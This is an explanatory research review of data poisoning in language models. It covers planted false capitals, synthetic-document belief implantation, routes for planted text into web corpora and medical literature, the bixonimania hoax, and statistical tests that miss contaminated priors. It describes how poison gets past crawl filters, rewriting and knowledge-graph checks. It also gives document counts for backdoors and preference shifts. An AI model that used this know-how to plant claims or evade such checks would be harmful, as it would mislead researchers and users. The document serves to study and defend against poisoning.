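Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models to give the wrong capitals for certain countries, then measured how often this made them get a decision that depended on the capital wrong. In the main runs, the training text contained about 20,000 true sentences about 43 capitals, plus up to 1,000 extra sentences for each of 11 target countries. The extra sentences named a false capital in the poisoned version ("The capital of France is Berlin") and the true one in the clean version. Both versions used the same number of sentences, positions, templates and random seed, because extra training of any kind can damage a model. In a separate run, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on a false capital scored 4.4 points lower on a general exam than it had before the training, but only 0.3 points lower than its clean counterpart.

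The decision comes from a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. Each city has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer cannot change the pick. The false capital can beat the true one only if the model's answers match it on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break favours it. The program's rule is fixed and the training text never mentions the game, so any change in the picks must come from the model's answers.

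Eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, trained with 1,000 false sentences per country, preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, the program picked the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, a rise of 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the clean models.

The program's error correction and the change of question both contribute to this gap. When Tian and Rizoiu asked the smallest model a single separating question, the answer favoured the false capital on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. If the four separating answers were independent, the chance of at least three favouring the false capital would be about 21% for the poisoned model and 7% for a clean one, close to the actual rates of 21.3% and 6.9%. The match is partly luck, since this calculation ignores ties and boards won by a third city, but it suggests that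 changing the question accounts for the fall from 100% to 42% and error correction for most of the rest.

A discovery system has no such error correction, so changing the question matters more for a prior. The direct questions measured which city the model preferred to end a sentence much like the planted ones. Ellis's method similarly scores the text of a hypothesis. AutoDiscovery has the model judge whether a statement is true, which is closer to the game's questions. The same poisoned model might therefore give a planted theory a much higher prior under Ellis's method than under AutoDiscovery's.

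Asking a model to reason in writing could make the planted claim affect its answers again. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models 231 questions about the capitals' currencies or continents. The answer matched the false city 63 times with a prompt to name the capital first, and once with a prompt to give only the final answer.

Poisoning also increased errors other than the planted one. Gemma 2 9B picked the correct city on 88.1% of boards after clean training and 61.7% after poisoning, a drop of 26.4 points, but it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. The rest of the added errors were other cities, because a mix of answers that fit the true capital and answers that fit the false one can point to a third city. Planting one theory might likewise help another that nobody had promoted, and an investigator who looked for the theory that had gained would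 then suspect the wrong people.

False sentences made up about 35% of the training text in the main runs with the smaller models, far more than anyone could plant in a web corpus.

### Correct answers with shifted odds

A model can answer a direct question correctly and still have a badly distorted prior. With 500 false sentences per country, the smallest model preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed the model's pick from the true capital to the false one. Differences between two clean models would explain only about three.

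In the cases that passed, the true capital's log-odds lead over the false one fell from 26.5 bits per token to 0.2. For a one-token name, the odds fell from about 100 million to one to nearly even. Checking only which answer the model preferred would have missed this change. But Bayes' rule uses the odds, so a few bits of misleading evidence would now be enough to reverse the conclusion.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked the same kind of log-odds during *continual pretraining*, in which developers keep training a finished model on new text. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 simple facts, written in styles ranging from news reports to forum posts. They varied the share of texts that gave a false version of a fact, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false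 answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and to over 55% when 90% or more were false.

The corpora contained only texts about the tested facts, so those shares are closer to $\varepsilon$, the planted share of the text on one question, than to a share of the whole web. A model that matched frequencies would give the true answer odds of 9 to 1 with 10% false texts, 1 to 1 with 50% and 1 to 9 with 90%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average log-odds that Churina and colleagues report convert to odds of between 20 and 55 to 1, about 1 to 4.5, and 1 to 90. So the model exaggerated whichever version was in the majority and leaned towards the false version when the texts were evenly split. Its written answers changed less than these odds suggest, which is another reason to measure both.

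Preferences changed little over long stretches of training, and then many switched within a short time. With only false texts, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays hidden until exposure passes a threshold. But they counted how many preferences had switched from true to false, and the capital experiments show that the odds can move far before a preference switches. A steady decline in the odds could therefore produce the same pattern. If so, a developer who tracked the odds would have earlier warning.

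In their results, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although models have presumably read far more about the common ones. This fits poorly with the argument that existing text protects a claim. With only 52 facts, though, the difference may reflect the particular questions more than scientific topics in general.

Early in training, the poisoned models could also generate justifications for their errors. When prompted to justify a false atomic number for helium, one model output that helium has four protons. With more training, the justifications broke down into repetition. False justifications are a particular concern in systems that use the language model to evaluate the evidence as well as the hypothesis, because the model may produce false support for the planted claim.

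Later training on true sentences does not necessarily restore the odds a model gives the truth over a planted falsehood. In one experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, the poisoned corpus contained both true and false sentences about each target country, and the models then trained on true ones. Afterwards, the poisoned and clean models both preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, but its typical lead was only about 7 bits per token in the poisoned models, compared with 19 to 24 bits in the clean ones.

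The results were worse when false sentences had replaced the true ones. Correction again restored the direct answers, but the program picked the right city on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models with the same extra training scored 88.4%. The corrected models also failed questions whose answers didn't depend on which capital was right, so they had lost some general ability to use the facts. The experiment used one small model in three runs, and a web corpus would normally still contain the true statements.

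Publishing a rebuttal of a planted theory might raise the theory's prior in the next model instead of lowering it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models treat the claim as true.

### A causal story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a causal claim, which is closer to most scientific hypotheses than a claim about a capital city. They took it from real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, in which users wrote that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

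They trained a small model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each. The 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training text, much less than in the capital experiments. The models answered 12 questions about the fires. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from the ten questions that did not mention arson. The three runs on misleading posts produced between 2 and 8 such answers out of 12.

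Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out which part of the posts mattered. Passages that mentioned arrests for arson led to false arrest claims in 67% of answers when they gave the number as 183, and in 58% even when they gave the correct number, 24. No answers made false arrest claims when the passages mentioned charges instead, regardless of the number.

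The models also kept overestimating how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, even after they had mostly stopped giving the figure 183. The researchers asked for the number and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong, so the posts caused only some of the errors.

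If scientific claims behave in the same way, a model trained on planted text about a lake could learn the claim that a virus kills the fish but none of the made-up figures meant to prove it. Searching the model's answers for those figures would miss the change. A correct explanation of the legal categories in the prompt did, however, remove the false arrest claim from all 12 answers that Tian and Rizoiu tested.

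### Why varied documents spread further

Planted claims spread much further in two studies that were not about attacks. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, wanted to control what models believe for use in safety research. They start with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model then writes tens of thousands of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbook passages and news articles, and they train another model on these documents. They use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts.

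*Believe It or Not* used this method to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, with 40,000 synthetic documents and the same number of ordinary web pages for each. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In tests, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial kitchens or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Its answers usually fitted the false claim, unless the claim was blatantly absurd. Training on a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. This may be the most worrying result for a discovery system, because a planted claim altered the model's judgement on a different scientific question.

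Most of the planted claims also survived challenge. Telling the model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, only slightly lowered its agreement with the claims. A second model that argued against the claims for four rounds often failed to change the answers. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Claims placed in the prompt spread about as widely as trained-in claims, but the model often dropped them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied, but these beliefs were also easier to overturn than those produced by training on documents written about each fact.

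The variety of the documents probably explains part of the contrast with the capital game. *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. More variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly increased the effect on indirect consequences and rough estimates. Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence templates for their capitals. A campaign that repeated one sentence might therefore raise the prior of little beyond that wording, while varied articles might also change the priors of related hypotheses. The studies also differ in model size and scoring, so running the capital game on a model trained on varied documents would help test this explanation.

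The apparent authority of the documents mattered little. *Believe It or Not* found no clear effect from replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or from removing them. Stating the claim directly and consistently helped much more than making the documents realistic. Rewriting technical language for lay readers weakened the effect on some tests, which fits the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found. A campaign might therefore need to use technical language, but it would not need to invoke famous people or institutions.

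Planted text may not have to state the claim. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports training models on people's reactions to situations and then testing for six underlying beliefs. None of the test replies appeared word for word in the training text. The shift was 39 percentage points for the one-third of test items that most resembled the training text, and 15 points for the one-third that least resembled it. Documents that take a theory for granted might therefore raise a model's prior for it and still pass a filter that looks for explicit claims.

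### How plausibility affects the result

A claim's plausibility made a large difference in both synthetic-document studies. Wang and colleagues used two kinds of multiple-choice question, an open question, and a stricter test in which the model saw the true and false versions together and had to choose the more likely one. On the stricter test, agreement with the planted claim was highest for false news events set after the model's knowledge cutoff, lower for false events set before it, and lowest for egregious falsehoods.

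A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but chose the correct inverse-square law when the prompt described both. Describing both theories in the prompt might therefore protect a system against absurd claims, but not if the system also uses the model to work out what each theory predicts. The error would then enter the data likelihood, where, as explained earlier, it can grow with every observation.

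*Believe It or Not* found that the probability the model gave to the false answer relative to the true one, before training on the claims, explained nearly 60% of the variation in how successfully the 24 claims were planted, on most tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success much less well. Two theories that scientists seriously dispute are both plausible, so they should be among the easier claims to plant.

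Plausible claims were also the hardest to detect. Classifiers trained on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model could tell most planted falsehoods from true statements, but they failed on every false event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five dated before it.

An informal study, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, used internal activations to estimate the probabilities that smaller models assigned to statements related to the planted claims. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate for false baking advice rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the estimates for its likely consequences hardly changed. Planting a stranger claim, that mathematical results depend on one's location, raised the estimate for its consequences from 0.44 to 0.60 and lowered the estimate for their negations from 0.54 to 0.28. In a 3-billion-parameter model,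 all three planted claims raised the estimates for their likely consequences, but the estimates for unrelated statements also changed.

In that study, the related statements that started out least probable rose the most. Plausibility may still matter, because improbable statements have more room to rise and training on falsehoods also narrowed the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 in the larger model. A similar change in a prior over hypotheses would help weak theories in general, including ones that no document had promoted. Distance from the training topic also seems to matter. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on political conversations had less effect on more distant questions, but still affected results on a test of gender bias.

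### The missing end-to-end experiment

No published study seems to have poisoned a corpus and then measured a posterior over scientific hypotheses, though separate studies have done parts of this. Igoe and colleagues built a benchmark of biological hypotheses that would be a suitable way to measure the outcome, and some of its measures isolate the effect of the evidence from the model's prior. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society* (2025) compares a model's hypotheses about good science before and after it judges real examples. Neither study involved poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu did poison their models, but their game has no observations to weigh against the planted claim.

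A full experiment would compare a poisoned model with a clean one on the same pair of hypotheses and the same observations. Measured in bits, the difference between their posterior log-odds is

$$\Delta_{\text{posterior}} = \Delta_{\text{prior}} + \Delta_{\text{evidence}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is the difference between their prior log-odds and $\Delta_{\text{evidence}}$ is the difference between the log Bayes factors they assign to the observations. If a separate program computes the data likelihoods, as in Ellis's system, $\Delta_{\text{evidence}}$ is zero and the whole shift in the prior passes into the posterior. The last step is then arithmetic, and only the prior needs measuring. If the language model interprets the evidence, both terms are unknown. Suppose planted text adds 6.7 bits to the virus theory's prior log-odds and also makes the model read 10 bits of evidence against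 the theory as 8. The posterior then shifts by 8.7 bits.

The hypotheses should be plausible and unfamiliar, with results that the models cannot have read. Researchers could use invented drugs and genes with simulated data, which would also avoid spreading false claims about real medicine. For each pair of rival hypotheses, they would write one set of varied documents in two versions that differ only in which hypothesis they support. A third version, the clean corpus, would support both equally. Each corpus should also contain a known number of ordinary passages about the same question, so that the researchers can set $\varepsilon$ and see whether the prior changes with it. None of the documents should mention the observations used later, or that evidence would count twice.

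After training, the researchers would measure the prior odds in several ways, because the capital experiments suggest that different methods will give different answers. They could add up the text probabilities of many paraphrases of each hypothesis, ask the model how probable each hypothesis is, and count how often it proposes each one unprompted. They would then supply the fixed observations and compare the posterior computed by a separate program with the one the model states. Adding observations one at a time would show whether the two models' probabilities converge as quickly as the theory predicts.

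The experiment need not be very large. The results of Graf and colleagues suggest a shift of about 0.9 bits, although this estimate depends on a guess about how much their questions varied. If the poisoned-minus-clean difference had a standard deviation of 2 bits across pairs of hypotheses, about 45 independent pairs would make an average shift of 0.9 bits three times its standard error. Several training runs would still be necessary, because random variation in a single run can affect all the pairs tested on that model. Small models trained from scratch, like those of Graf and colleagues, would be enough to measure text probabilities. Testing how a model interprets experimental results would require a more capable one, and the cheapest way to get one would be to continue pretraining an existing open model.

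## Measurements and cases: how planted text reaches corpora and the scientific record

In all of these training experiments, researchers put the planted documents into the training data themselves. An outsider has to publish a text and hope that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) picks it up. The text then has to get through conversion to plain text and a series of filters that discard most of what the crawler collected. Researchers have estimated the chances of getting through these steps for a few kinds of text, mostly by simulation, because planting false claims on the live web could hurt people. One researcher did publish a false medical claim openly, and several chatbots repeated it, though probably not because they had trained on it.

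### Expired links and frozen copies

The best-known early estimates come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could get anything into the training data, whereas most earlier work had assumed that an attacker could change the data and studied the consequences. They found two ways, both of which relied on a delay between someone collecting or checking the data and someone else using them.

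Collections of captioned images often store only the web address of each image, so everyone who uses a collection has to download the images again. Web addresses expire, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users receive. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections would have cost $60. To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired addresses, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that someone could have tampered with. They also searched two collections for addresses that had changed hands and now served different images, but found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness. The only suspicious address showed advertisements.

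The other way matters more for language models because it involves Wikipedia. Wikipedia asks developers to use the copies it releases twice a month instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but about a third of the removals take more than an hour. False text that is online when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia, and from 0.95% to 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attack well below these figures.

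Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The publisher of an image collection can release a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that changes if the file is altered. Six collections now have published hashes. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply its volunteers' corrections before release. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

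Neither remedy would do much about a false scientific claim. A hash can confirm that a file hasn't changed since its publisher recorded the hash, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Waiting a day helps only if an editor recognises the text as false, which is much easier with vandalism than with a plausible sentence about an obscure protein. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose articles with few active editors. They also point out that a crawl of the general web has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to correct it.

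### From a comment section to a corpus

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of a modern corpus. Graf and colleagues report that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives a large part of the public web. In addition to the training experiments described earlier, they estimated how often text that a stranger adds to an ordinary web page would end up in such a corpus. They focused on comment sections, where many sites let outsiders post.

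They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through the same kinds of text extraction and filtering that Dolma 3 uses. They put none of the planted text on a real site. The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
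|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages, and the overall rate is about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

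The filters discard about 19 of every 20 poisoned pages, but they discard pages with their original comments almost as often. The pass rates were 5.5% for poisoned pages and 7.2% for pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The filters score whole pages, and one false comment has little effect on the score of a long page in good English. A developer should therefore not conclude from the high discard rate that the filters can recognise poison.

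Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a backdoor. At a rate of 0.13%, getting that many into a corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Shifting a preference between two companies in the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took roughly 10,000 short passages, by the estimate given earlier, and getting those in at the same rate would take attempts on more than seven million pages. The second figure is more relevant to a prior, and it would require a very large spam campaign.

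Both figures are rough and could be too high or too low. The 3.4% counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, although nobody would try to comment there, so the figures overstate the work involved. But in a separate count of pages with comments, only 23% accepted posts from people without an account, and some of those sites will also have moderators or spam protection that a stored copy of the page doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues used a single filtering process. The large AI companies have their own crawlers and filters, and text could survive those at quite different rates.

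They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% assumes that someone has commented on every page that allows comments, which no campaign would manage. It is also a share of the raw crawl, whereas Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus.

Advertisements are the other way to put text on strangers' pages at scale, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load. Loading 10,000 pages in a full browser filled most of the slots, but the little text that a crawler could read came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

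Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, it removed most of the artificial patterns that backdoors use. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. This is expected, since a good rewriter keeps the meaning of a text, and a planted claim can still work when reworded.

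Rewriting might make a surviving claim more effective. It would give a careless comment the formal style that models favoured in the experiments by Li and colleagues. It would also vary the wording of a comment posted many times, and varied wording helped claims spread in the synthetic-document experiments. Nobody seems to have compared how the original and rewritten versions affect a trained model, though adding this comparison to the experiments that Graf and colleagues ran would take fairly little extra work.

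### One false abstract among 3.8 million

Alber and colleagues report in their supplement that research papers and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, supply most of the medical concepts in The Pile. Someone promoting a scientific hypothesis would therefore have good reason to plant text in that literature rather than in a comment section.

The closest published experiment is in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), by Yang, Xu and colleagues. They poisoned a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships, so their result concerns neither the training of a language model nor live search. A program had built the graph from 3,818,528 paper abstracts, recording a link wherever a sentence related two of the 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. A second program used the pattern of links to rank all the drugs by their apparent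 relevance to a given disease. Companies and academic laboratories use such rankings to look for new uses for drugs.

Yang and colleagues first added one false link directly to the graph, between a drug they wanted to promote and a target disease. The share of promoted drugs ranked first for their disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%. They then left the graph alone and added one false abstract, written with the help of a language model, to the millions of real ones. After the first program processed the enlarged collection, 71.3% of drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 to the top ten. They ran both tests on their own copy of the data and published none of the abstracts as research.

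One abstract can have such a large effect because a link in the graph is either present or absent. If nobody has studied a drug and a disease together, the first paper to do so creates a link that no other paper contradicts. When papers disagree about the kind of link, the program takes a majority vote. The earlier formula for the planted share of the text on a question, $\varepsilon = n/(n+m)$, describes this well. For one planted abstract, $\varepsilon$ is 1 if there are no others, and 0.1 if nine genuine abstracts contradict it and so outvote it. Yang and colleagues found that rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote, as this argument predicts.

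A language model would not react so strongly to a single abstract, judging by the fine-tuning runs on false facts described earlier. The graph experiment also suggests this. Of the three ranking methods Yang and colleagues tried, the least affected was the one that shares most of its parameters across the whole graph, so that no single link controls any of them. A language model shares its parameters even more widely. For a learned prior, the experiment is therefore a better guide to which claims are exposed than to how many documents an attacker would need.

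The graph also produces ranks rather than probabilities, and it contains no prior to multiply by a data likelihood. But researchers use rankings to choose which hypotheses to test. If a laboratory can test only ten drugs, a promoted drug in the top ten displaces one that deserved to be there. The experiment would presumably show that the promoted drug doesn't work, but the displaced drug, now in eleventh place, would go untested. Good data on the ten tested drugs would not reveal this displacement, which also threatens discovery systems with a small pool of candidates.

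Yang and colleagues built a program that removes suspicious links. At its strictest setting, it weakened the attack but also discarded many real links, which made the rankings worse. A detector based on GPT-4 let through 78.2% of the false abstracts even at a strict setting, and human readers couldn't easily tell them from real ones. A graph built from biology preprints, which aren't peer reviewed, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. Larger graphs with more kinds of items were harder to poison.

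These results weaken the case for checking a poisoned model's answers against a knowledge graph, as Alber and colleagues proposed. If a program built the graph from the same literature the model trained on, a false paper could corrupt both, and the check would confirm the error. A graph that experts reviewed by hand would be safer but slower to include new findings.

### An invented eye disease

The best-documented case of a false scientific claim passing from the web into chatbots' answers is bixonimania, an invented condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show her students how text on the internet ends up in language models, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team published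 two blog posts and two preprints about it in the spring of 2024.

Osmanovic Thunström planted the text deliberately, as a demonstration, and later explained what she had done. The hoax was designed to be easy to spot. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", his university doesn't exist, and the text includes thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." Osmanovic Thunström also consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit any harm.

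By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in Nature. Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that did not name the disease.

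The claim then entered the scientific record when a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Whoever cited the preprint presumably hadn't read it and didn't mean to deceive anyone. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. The preprint server acted in April, three days after Nature ran the story. Its notice on *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". That preprint had been online for 23 months.

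Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal article made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. The article was an endorsement from people who had no connection with her. A system that discounted her team's texts as a single campaign would still have counted the article as independent support unless it detected that the article relied entirely on the preprint.

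### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

A chatbot can repeat a claim because it learned the claim during training or because it has just found it on the web. Only training changes a learned prior, because pages found through search go into the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) reports that early chatbots answered mainly from their training data and that companies later added web search. Western University's *Using Web Search and Memory Functions to Make Your Chatbot Experience Safer* explains that a chatbot with web search turns the user's question into a search query, opens some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them.

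Osmanovic Thunström attributes the spread of bixonimania to Common Crawl, which would mean that the models learned it in training. The dates make this unlikely for the first answers. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and chatbots were repeating the name in April. If they had learned it in training, the companies would have had to collect and filter the posts, train new models on them and release those models within about six weeks. A chatbot using live search could have found the posts as soon as a search engine indexed them. One of the two preprints cannot have contributed to the April answers by either route, because the server did not post it until 6 May.

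The small number of documents also suggests that the chatbots found the hoax through search rather than training. Every pretraining experiment covered here needed far more than four texts to change a model, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because a made-up name has no competing text. A search engine only has to find one page that uses the word. Several chatbots also corrected their answers soon after the hoax became public in April 2026. Such a quick change is easier to explain if they were retrieving news reports than if their developers had retrained them, though developers can also block a particular answer by hand.

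Later answers could have come from either source. Scientific American describes chatbots suggesting the condition in 2025. By then, companies had released models trained on text from 2024, and other people may have copied or discussed the original posts.

When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual explanations and mentioned screens. A hypothesis with a small prior behaves similarly when the data eliminate its rivals. Suppose an invented condition starts with a probability of 0.1%, and the patient's answers are a thousand times as probable under it as under the other explanations taken together. Its probability rises to about 50%. A discovery system would make this kind of calculation, although the chatbots did not. A planted hypothesis vague enough that no observation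 counts strongly against it could therefore become more probable each time a better-defined rival failed.

The two routes need different remedies. If a false page reaches a system through live search, removing the page or adding a clear withdrawal notice can help immediately. If the claim has entered a corpus, withdrawing the original leaves copies in older crawls, and a model already trained on them won't change until someone retrains or replaces it. Search is easier to attack because one well-placed page may be enough, but the effects should also be easier to find because the system can list the pages it read.

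Claims that chatbots find through live search can also enter later training data. Axios reports simulations by Graphite in which models that relied on AI-generated reference pages became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations. Graphite advises businesses on their visibility in AI search, so it has an interest in the result, and its simulations cover only search. But if people publish chatbots' answers as web pages, the next crawl may collect them. A later model could then learn a claim that an earlier one had looked up, without anyone planting another document.

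A search can return false observations as well as false claims. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested AI research agents that found falsified datasets online. This attack changes the measurements but not the learned prior.

Bixonimania could help to separate the effects of training from those of web search. Researchers could take open models with known training dates, run them without web access and compare the probability each one gives to statements about the disease with the probability it gives to similar statements about an unpublished, made-up name. Models trained on text from before March 2024 should give similar probabilities for both names. If models trained on text from the next two years give higher probabilities for bixonimania, the planted text has probably changed what they learned, and the size of the difference in bits would directly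 measure a shifted prior outside the laboratory. Corpora from after April 2026 will include many articles explaining that the disease is fake, so testing models trained on them would show whether ordinary news reports can backfire in the way that Mayne and colleagues found with fine-tuning documents.

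## Statistical tests of the prior itself

People who use a discovery system usually can't read the corpus behind its language model, but they can see the prior probabilities the model supplies. Statisticians have several tests for whether a prior suits the data, none of which requires knowing where the prior came from. They designed these tests to catch honest mistakes, though, and a contaminated prior can often pass them.

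### Does the prior make the observations surprising?

Bayes' rule produces a posterior from any prior, and nothing in the posterior shows that the prior and the data disagree. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed a separate check, now called a *prior predictive check*. Before an experiment, the theories and their priors together give every possible result a marginal likelihood. After the experiment, the researcher adds up the marginal likelihoods of the actual result and of all the results that were no more probable:

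$$\text{tail probability} = \Pr\big(p(D') \le p(D)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the observed result and $D'$ is a random result drawn from those predictions. A small tail probability means that a result this improbable would rarely occur if the prior and the theories were right, so either something rare has happened or one of those assumptions is wrong.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example in which the prior for an unknown success rate is centred on 20% and carries about as much weight as 20 earlier trials. The experiment adds ten more trials. Three successes give a tail probability above 0.4, which is no cause for concern, but eight give 0.0013, which calls the prior into question.

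A small tail probability doesn't show which assumption failed. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) attribute the failure to the theories if the data are surprising under all of them. If some theory explains the data well but the prior puts most of its weight on others, there is a *prior-data conflict*. They prove that only the part of the data that helps to choose between the theories carries information about the prior, so they test for a conflict by calculating the tail probability from that part alone. In a series of trials, this part is the number of successes, and their order is irrelevant.

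Both tests work well against a prior concentrated on a theory that fits badly. Box considers a prior that puts practically all its weight on a success rate of exactly 20%. The posterior stays at 20% whatever the data are, so Bayes' rule cannot correct the error. But eight successes in ten trials give a tail probability of 0.00008, so the researcher would know that something was wrong.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes tests for prior-data conflict as assessing whether the prior puts all its mass in the tails of the likelihood, that is, on values that the data make improbable. A contaminated prior is harder to catch because it leaves some mass elsewhere. Suppose the original prior treated every success rate as equally plausible, and planted text then moved a share $\varepsilon$ of the prior's mass to a rate of exactly 20%. The table shows the result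 after eight successes in ten trials.

| Share given to the planted claim | Tail probability | Posterior of the planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 0.0004 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.00008 | 100% |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test misses contamination below about 82%. This matters little here, because the data have already refuted the claim in those cases.

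The misses matter more when the planted theory fits fairly well, as the virus theory does in the lake example. The test requires the probability of every record the researchers might have collected. Suppose that the oxygen and mine theories each spread their probability evenly over the same 50 possible records, and the virus theory spreads its own evenly over 100, including those 50. The actual record is one of the 50, so its probabilities under the three theories are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, as before. With the clean prior, each of the 50 has a marginal likelihood of 0.0199 and each of the others 0.0001. With half of the prior moved to the virus theory, the figures are 0.01495 and 0.00505. No possible record is more probable than the actual one under either prior, so the tail probability is 1, its maximum, in both cases. The test therefore fails to detect a change that raises the virus theory's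 posterior from 0.5% to 34% and increases log loss by only 0.41 bits.

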